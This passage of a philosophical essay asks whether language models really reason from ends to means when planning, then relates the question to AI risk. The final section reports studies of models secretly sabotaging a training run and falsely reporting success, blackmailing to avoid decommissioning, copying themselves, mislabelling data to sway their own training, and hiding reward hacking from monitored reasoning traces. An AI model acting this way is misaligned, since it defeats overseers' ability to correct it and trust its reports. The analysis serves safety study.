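Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that language models succeed only by interpolation, meaning they solve only problems close enough to their training examples. Even if that is true, the models may still use inference. For example, the problem with D on B is very close to the original, but a planner with no stored rule for covered blocks needs means-end inference to solve it.

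### Inference done in advance

Sometimes a planner does no new reasoning because it did the reasoning earlier. A commuter who once worked out a route from a map may now drive it without thinking. Veloso and Carbonell define expertise as the rapid selection and use of "compiled experience". Kambhampati also sees fine-tuning as a form of compilation, but not as evidence of planning.

We have good reason to count a stored plan as inferred. A mathematician who has proved a theorem still knows it by inference when she uses it later without repeating the proof. A commuter turns left at the bridge because that way leads to work, even when he isn't thinking about it. If only fresh reasoning counted, we would have to say that experts reason least about what they understand best, because that is where they rely most on what they have already worked out.

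The case against is that a habit can outlast its reason, so having once had a good reason for an action doesn't make it a response to the present goal. The same commuter may set off towards the office on a day off. Likewise, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may once have had an excellent reason to press.

I think a stored plan still counts as inferred if the planner can still use the original reasons for its steps to revise it. Two commuters may have worked out the same route in the same way years ago and driven it ever since. When a bridge on the route closes, the one who remembers that the left turn was for crossing the river will look for another way across, while the one who remembers only the sequence of turns will drive up to the barrier. PRIAR's links and PRODIGY's recorded reasons make this kind of revision possible. Their stored plans can therefore meet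 grade 1 even when the new problem requires no repairs, because the program has checked that each step still does its job and would have changed the plan if one didn't.

With a trained model, it is less clear that anyone ever did the reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues, in their paper against calling traces "thinking", describe reinforcement learning on checked answers as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's weights. They cite a dictum attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence is shifting the test part of "generate and test" into the generator. But when VAL accepts a plan during training, it doesn't work out which step to take. The model may come to unstack C because unstacking C has worked, just as a frog snaps at small moving things because doing so fed its ancestors, without the frog or its ancestors having reasoned that it would.

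Training could leave a set of plans in the weights, or a recipe, or a routine that checks preconditions before each step. If it leaves the routine, the test has moved into the generator, and the model makes the inference afresh every time it plans. Brinkmann and colleagues' small network learned backward chaining from correct routes alone. Inferring from that training that the network merely recalled routes would be a version of what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", which is mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The model that Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn fine-tuned on solved problems had apparently stored something much narrower.

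## Who does the inferring when a solver finds the plan?

A language model doesn't need a planning routine in its weights if it can pass the problem to a program that has one. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate a problem description into PDDL. The classical planner Fast Downward then searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan into English. A person had already written the domain file, with the rules for each action, so GPT-4 wrote only the task file.

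This combination solved 97 of 140 tasks, which were split evenly across seven domains. GPT-4 solved 24 when it wrote the plans itself. The combination solved none without a sample translation from the same domain in the prompt. In one attempt without a sample, GPT-4 made up a fact called "empty" and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

### "Throw away the soup can"

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a home robot with one gripper. The user asked it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can on the side table. These are some of the lines GPT-4 wrote:

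| Line in the task file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(at soup-can side-table)` | The can starts on the side table |
| `(hand-empty)` | The gripper is holding nothing |
| `(= (distance coffee-table pantry) 20)` | The pantry is 20 units from the coffee table |
| `(at mustard-bottle pantry)` | Goal: the bottle is in the pantry |
| `(at soup-can recycle-bin)` | Goal: the can is in the recycling bin |
| `(:metric minimize (total-cost))` | Prefer the cheapest plan |

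The planner had the robot carry the bottle to the side table and leave it there, throw away the can, then pick up the bottle again and take it to the pantry, at a total cost of 22. When GPT-4 planned alone, it had the robot take the bottle to the pantry and then come back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner came up with the clever step of briefly leaving the bottle on the side table.

### Mistakes a planner can't catch

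A planner works on whatever problem the files describe. The table shows what happens to the three-block tower when the files contain a mistake.

| Mistake | What the planner returns |
|---|---|
| The goal mentions a block D that the file never declares | An error message |
| The starting facts leave out "B is clear" | No plan |
| The goal leaves out "A on B" | Two actions: pick up B, stack B on C |
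| The goal has each "on" the wrong way round | A plan for the tower upside down |
| "Pick up" no longer requires the block to be clear | Four actions: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B |

In the last case C never leaves the top of A, so the plan ends with A on B, B on C and C on A. VAL would accept this plan if given the same faulty rules.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects and incomplete starting facts among the errors that planners reliably expose. Errors that leave the problem solvable are harder to find, and they used to be very common. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a task file described the right problem, regardless of what it named the objects. A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's files, but only 24.8% were correct.

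Newer models have largely closed this gap in simple domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 described the right problem at least 93% of the time in Blocksworld and two other classical domains. For problems involving time or quantities such as fuel, at least 93% of their files passed every automatic check, but no more than 25% matched the reference file. Some mismatches may be harmless, since there is often more than one correct way to write a problem, but others change the task. In one example, a rover was supposed to sample some soil and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1 mini's file included the sample but left out the requirement to minimise recharges.

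The choice of formal language also affects how many mistakes a model makes. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports that 94% of the files models wrote in a version of PDDL with durations left out a dependency between actions, and nearly all had incomplete goals. A planner could still solve such files with plans that skipped necessary actions. These errors were rare when the models wrote for a different kind of solver that needed fewer details spelled out.

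### Programs that write the problem

Even a model that translates perfectly has trouble with a request like "there are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are in one stack", because a short sentence becomes thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, ask the model for a Python program that prints the task file instead. For the even-numbered blocks, the core of such a program could be:

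```
even = [f"b{i}" for i in range(2, 10001, 2)]
facts = [f"(on {a} {b})" for a, b in zip(even, even[1:])]
facts += [f"(clear {even[0]})", f"(ontable {even[-1]})"]
```

These three lines produce 5,001 facts. They also put block 2 on top, a detail the programmer has to decide because it isn't in the sentence.

The strongest models tested, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote correct programs at every size, up to 100 blocks or 100 children waiting for sandwiches. When they wrote the file out in full, they still managed 80 to 90% of problems with 300 children but couldn't finish those with 1,000. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder, often assigned children to the wrong tables, and a planner would have delivered their sandwiches to those tables.

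These scores measure only translation. The planner ran out of time on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared each task file with a correct one and counted an exact match as a success, even though no plan had been found for some of those problems.

### Programs that guide the search

A model can also help with the search itself. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write a heuristic in Python for each of eight domains. Each model wrote 25 versions per domain. The researchers kept the version that solved the most practice problems and tested it on 90 larger ones.

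| Heuristic | Planner | Solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard general-purpose heuristic | Pyperplan, a slow teaching program | 243 |
| Best of six general-purpose heuristics | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Best heuristic from machine learning | Fast Downward | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |

R1's heuristics cost about $6 in total. They did best in Blocksworld and Spanner, and worse than the standard heuristic in Floortile.

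The Blocksworld heuristic adds 1 for each block in the goal that is out of place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. At the start of the three-block puzzle, A scores 3 because it is out of place and has C on top, and B scores 1, for a total of 4. Unstacking C lowers the total to 2, while picking up B leaves it at 4, so the search tries unstacking C first. R1 turned a precondition, that a block must be clear before the hand can move it, into advice about which moves are worth trying. It did this once for the whole domain, before it saw any test problems.

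A bad heuristic slows the search down but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still applies the rules in the PDDL file. Corrêa and colleagues describe work by Silver and colleagues in which the model instead writes a program that solves any problem in a domain without searching. If that program follows the all-to-the-table recipe, running it requires no further inference. Any means-end inference happened when the model wrote the program, though the model may have just remembered the recipe.

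### Is the model only a translator?

The most natural account of LLM+P is that the planner infers and GPT-4 translates. This account fits what happens when GPT-4 writes the problem file incorrectly. The planner may still reason correctly, but to a plan for the wrong problem, much as a mathematician may correctly prove the wrong theorem if an interpreter garbles the question. The mistake is in GPT-4's translation, and GPT-4 may not notice it, because its only remaining job is to put the plan into English.

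Reasoning models don't always limit themselves to translating the problem, though. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that models often start solving the problem in their traces before they write the formal program, and sometimes reach the full answer. In one scheduling problem, this solving took up 45% of the trace and was wasted, because the program then searched for the answer independently. In other cases the program prints the answer from the trace, so the output looks as if a solver had found it but is only as reliable as the model's reasoning.

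Telling the models not to do this reduced it by about a quarter. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders, and giving the real values only to the finished program, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. So someone who wants to know where a plan came from can arrange for the solver to find it, but can't assume the solver found it just because one was used.

### A planner as pencil and paper

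Another answer is that the model and the planner infer together. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that tools can be part of a person's mind. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes their best-known example, a person with Alzheimer's disease who looks things up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of that person's thinking because it does what memory does for other people. By the same argument, when a person works out a long division on paper, the paper is part of the system that does the division.

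A planner does more than paper. Someone dividing on paper still carries out every step, whereas GPT-4 carried out none of the search. A calculator is a closer comparison, because the person who types in the numbers doesn't multiply them, although the person and the calculator together do. Critics of Clark and Chalmers would add that two things can work closely together without one becoming part of the other.

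The argument is also stronger for some arrangements than for others. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes Clark and Chalmers as requiring a "two-way interaction" between the person and the tool. Information in LLM+P mostly flows one way, from request to file to plan. If the file leaves out the soup can, the prompt still contains the full request, but nothing checks the file against it. It would be odd to treat the model and solver as a single reasoner with a goal that only the model has.

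In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built a system with more of this interaction. The model writes the domain file as well as the task file, runs the planner, and can revise both files repeatedly, within a limit. It can also ask a second copy of the model, which doesn't see the PDDL, to compare the plan with the original request. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system solved 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 74.5% when the same model planned directly.

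In a domain where a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, models often left out the rule that the arm can't take a ring from under another one. The planner then produced plans that relied on this omission, as it did with the circular tower. Without the second copy's comparison with the request, success on the ring problems fell from 93% to 40%, and overall success fell by 20.8 percentage points. Here the model did notice that the formal description was wrong, at least often enough to raise the success rate.

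This makes Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement awkward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists it alongside reliable availability and easy access, and says that a tool people check is "consulted, not extended". But a model that automatically accepted the planner's output would miss every mistake in the file. If the question is whether the model and planner together reason well about the user's goal, checking should count in their favour. Feedback from the planner alone isn't enough to catch every mistake. Monti and colleagues gave models the planner's error messages and up to three attempts at their Sokoban corridors, but a corridor of the wrong length still has a solution, so it triggers no error.

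### Choosing the end and the actions

On a third view, the search is the least interesting part, and the model does the practical reasoning that matters when it decides what the goal is and which actions are available. The car-wash question supports this view. Suppose a model writes a domain file in which washing a car requires only that its owner be at the car wash. The planner will return a plan in which the owner walks there, which is correct given the file. Once the file says that the car has to be there too, the planner can't leave it behind, so all the difficulty is in writing down that precondition.

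If this is the model's contribution, it should notice when a request doesn't fit the available facts and actions. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 goals of the kind that video-game testers write, half of which were impossible to express in the domain provided. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96% of the goals correctly, and each wrote a formal goal for only two to four of the 45 impossible ones. The prompt explained why a goal might be impossible to express, and an earlier version without that explanation had led to many more false translations.

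Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check files against the requests. They reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. It had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files, including the rover's, and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The reason given for one rejection was that a crate couldn't be clear while standing on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top. A model that makes such factual errors is unlikely to judge reliably what an action requires. The test used a small model, and Rosa and colleagues didn't report a similar review for the stronger ones.

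Deciding what counts as the end is part of practical reasoning, but it isn't means-end inference. A customer who tells a builder exactly what to build has made important decisions but left the builder to work out the steps. In LLM+P the planner finds the steps, so a correct plan isn't evidence that GPT-4 reaches even grade 1, the minimum for means-end inference. R1's Blocksworld heuristic is better evidence about the model, because it connects a goal to the obstacles to reaching it. But the researchers ran 25 attempts and chose the best, so R1 didn't have to recognise which one worked.

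## Why does the answer matter for AI risk?

DeepSeek-R1's Blocksworld heuristic treats toy blocks as obstacles, which is harmless. But some AI safety researchers worry that a far more capable system with a goal in the real world would work out that people are obstacles too, since people can switch it off, change its goal or take away its resources.

The argument requires only that a system has a goal and can reason from ends to means well enough to discover what would help achieve it. The system doesn't have to want to survive or dislike people. If language models only retrieve plans, the argument doesn't apply to them, though they may be dangerous for other reasons.

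### A robot that fetches coffee

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that very different final goals lead to the same few intermediate ones. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that proves theorems both need electricity, and neither can work while switched off. Concealment can also become an intermediate goal if people would stop the system once they knew what it was doing.

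*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) makes the idea of an intermediate goal precise enough to test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

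Another of their examples is a coffee robot that someone may switch off. Suppose the coffee gives the robot a utility of 1, someone will switch the robot off 30% of the time unless it blocks the switch, and blocking the switch lowers the robot's utility by 0.05.

| | Block the switch | Leave the switch alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| If the robot is certain to stay on | 0.95 | 1.00 |

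The robot does better by blocking the switch, but only because this keeps it on. In symbols, an agent that takes action *a* intends outcome *o* if, for some alternative *a*′,

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed),

where *U* is the expected value to the agent. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

If blocking the switch carried a penalty of 0.4, perhaps because the owner would notice and take longer to trust the robot with coffee again, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence describes what tends to help a system reach a goal, but the system's other options and aims can outweigh that benefit.

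Ward and colleagues also have a behavioural version of the test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does, much like contingency degradation in rats. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana", as a planner should when an intermediate step is complete.

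The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

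### How much planning does the danger require?

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes planning an explicit condition of the danger. It considers systems that are highly capable, have strategic awareness and engage in "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), he defines strategic awareness as planning with models that represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power.

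Carlsmith includes planning because it separates the danger of power-seeking AI from ordinary accidents. A system that sought power as a means to its goal would resist people's efforts to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. Systems that don't seek power can also do great harm, but he argues that people can contain them more easily because they won't try to keep the power they have.

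Carlsmith's condition is less strict than many philosophical accounts of inference because it doesn't require any particular algorithm or form of representation. A system only has to approximate choosing actions for their predicted results, closely enough that this description helps people predict its behaviour. He applies the same standard to humans, since people also dispute whether humans really plan by modelling outcomes and picking the best. Grade 1, working out means from a represented goal, would probably be enough if it covered subjects such as persuasion and computer security. The system wouldn't need to plan equally well with nonsense names.

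In a footnote, Carlsmith considers making the argument without goals or planning, by asking how trained behaviour might carry over to new situations. He is open to this, but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on something like agentic planning.

### Would a copied plan be any safer?

A model does not need to reason from ends to means to commit a harmful act that people have already described, and a single such act does the same damage either way. Training text contains accounts of blackmail, fraud and sabotage, and many stories about machines that refuse to let people switch them off. A model that retrieves a plan from this text and has access to email can carry it out.

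A retrieved plan may be harder to prevent in one respect. A model that resists shutdown because machines in stories do so might keep resisting after its task is finished, whereas a planner that resists in order to finish the task would then have no reason to.

But inference makes a system's behaviour harder to anticipate. Developers can test for known harmful plans, whereas a system that infers can find a plan that depends on details of its situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at a fictional AI lab and objected to an experiment. The project lead overruled it. In its trace, Gemini wrote that cancelling the run would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It then read the code, found a way to make the training have no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded.

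Gemini could have learned the general idea of quiet sabotage from its training text. But its method relied on a weakness in this particular program, which it found by reading the code. That is good evidence of means-end inference, although Gemini could also have been adapting a technique it remembered.

Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. The other 11 models together interfered secretly once in 220 runs. These rates don't measure how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for scenarios that led models to misbehave and had refined this one partly using Gemini.

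Inference also helps a system continue when someone blocks its first route. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company was misreporting a safety result, and managers told it to drop the matter. It tried to email outside reviewers, but the message was blocked, and it couldn't post in a channel shared with other companies. It then gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her write a post. It kept pursuing the same goal by different means, as one would expect of a planner. But stories about whistleblowers also tend to have one obstacle after another, so this sequence is weaker evidence of inference than the sabotage.

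### Blackmail as reasoning or as fiction

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* is the best-known test of whether models will harm people to protect a goal. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the models in the study read a fictional company's emails and faced conflicts over their goals. They often acted against the company and their possible replacement, sometimes through simulated blackmail.

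In one version of the study, the model's goal was to serve American interests. It learned that an executive was about to decommission it and was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from models that chose blackmail. They reasoned that decommissioning would end their ability to serve the goal, so they had to prevent it, and that the affair gave them leverage. This closely follows the argument for instrumental convergence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) also interprets the study as a case of an assigned goal leading to self-preservation through instrumental reasoning.

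The same paper describes tests in which OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and found messages saying that it would soon be replaced. In about 2% of these tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. So it rarely tried to preserve itself, even when doing so would have served its goal. Other aims may have outweighed the goal, or o1 may not have inferred that preserving itself would help achieve it.

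Kutasov and colleagues prefer another explanation for the blackmail. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what its training text had led it to expect of an AI in that situation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that giving GPT-4.1 the role of "principal" cut blackmail from 65% to 11% in a scenario involving an affair.

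None of these changes made blackmail a less effective way to avoid decommissioning, so the models weren't just calculating how to survive. But the changes may have given the models a reason not to use blackmail. Similarly, most people who fear losing their jobs don't blackmail their managers, but that doesn't show that those who do can't reason.

Another result suggests that reasons affect how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI avoiding similar misconduct, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. A model that only retrieved responses to familiar situations should have learned more from the first set. The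 more effective examples might also have taught the model to play a more principled character.

Acting out a story and reasoning from ends to means are compatible. A model playing a ruthless AI could work out what that AI should do, just as the crime novelist plans a character's bank robbery. The story explains where the goal comes from, which matters for grade 3 (having an end of one's own), but not how the model finds the means. Blackmail is a poor test of whether it reasons its way to them, because the emails put the threat and the affair side by side, and anyone familiar with thrillers could guess that blackmail comes next.

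Comparing the scenario with and without a goal conflict doesn't show whether the model is planning or acting out a story either. If the company's plans no longer threaten the model's goal, a planner should stop blackmailing because blackmail no longer serves that goal, and a model acting out a story should stop because the story no longer has a crisis. A better test keeps the story the same and changes which action serves the goal.

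### Does the choice follow the consequences?

Lynch and colleagues came close to this test when they asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label for each was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave as Claude had. In another version, they attached the same consequence to the label "compliant".

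When the correct label would discourage refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong one 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When the consequence was reversed, these rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so a fixed habit of calling such refusals "compliant" would have produced the same errors in each. The models must therefore have taken into account what their label would do.

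This is good evidence for grade 1, but the problem was easy. The prompt stated what each label would lead to, so the models didn't have to find a chain of actions themselves. Some errors also had other causes. Mythos Preview chose the wrong label 27.8% of the time when the prompt mentioned no consequence, and in the cases the researchers inspected, models tended to reinterpret a refusal as following some higher instruction.

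Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time when the prompt allowed it to decline. Models from other companies were much less affected. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so other models might react more strongly to different transcripts.

A model may also be able to work out a plan but not use that ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by estimating a model's abilities from parts of a task, then measuring how fully the model uses them on the whole task. For example, a model might be able to take careful measurements but stop after one. A model's failure to pursue a harmful goal therefore doesn't prove that it is unable to pursue one.

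### Reading the plan in time

If a model has to write out a long plan, a person or another program can read it before the model acts. Gemini's trace contained a plain-English plan to sabotage the experiment. Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could let models scheme without alerting a monitor. The limit Xu and colleagues found on unwritten search is therefore reassuring, as they point out, if it also holds for other kinds of planning.

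But a harmful plan can be short. The reasoning behind the blackmail has about three steps: decommissioning would defeat the goal, the executive can stop the decommissioning, and the affair gives the model power over the executive. On the star graphs, GPT-5.4 managed seven steps without writing anything down. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because inferring what an executive will do is harder than following a listed edge. Still, the limit offers more protection against long plans than short ones.

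Doubts about whether traces describe how models reach their answers matter somewhat less here, because a monitor can work with partly inaccurate traces as long as dangerous plans usually leave some sign in the trace. The greater worry is that training could remove these signs without removing the behaviour.

For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

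Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126. The unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would fall from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would think the problem had improved slightly. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

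This result means that developers can make traces less reliable as evidence by training against them. Traces still have some use, since the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its traces, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. If the monitor is itself a language model, it may share the objections of the model it monitors. The labelling experiment shows how such a monitor might misreport what it has read.

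### What depends on the philosophical answer

Some safety measures make sense whether models infer or retrieve, while others depend on the difference.

| Safety conclusion | Does it depend on whether models infer? |
|---|---|
| Limit what a model can do without approval | No. A copied plan can do the same damage. |
| Testing for known harmful plans is enough | Yes. A system that infers could find others. |
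| Models with very different goals will tend to resist shutdown | Yes, if the reason is instrumental convergence. |
| Monitors should read traces | Mostly no. A trace can reveal a recalled plan as well as an inferred one. |
| Removing the reason for a harmful act will prevent it | Yes. A habit may continue without its reason. |

None of these conclusions depends on Boghossian's taking condition, the requirement that a thinker take its premises to support its conclusion. A system that failed this condition could still change its plan whenever someone blocked it. The part of the philosophical dispute that helps predict danger is whether a system's steps depend on its goal and on what it represents about its actions, and over what range of subjects.

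How long the danger lasts depends partly on whether the model has a goal of its own. A model that takes its goal from a prompt may drop it when the conversation ends, but one with a stable goal could pursue it across many conversations, including ones where nobody has mentioned it.
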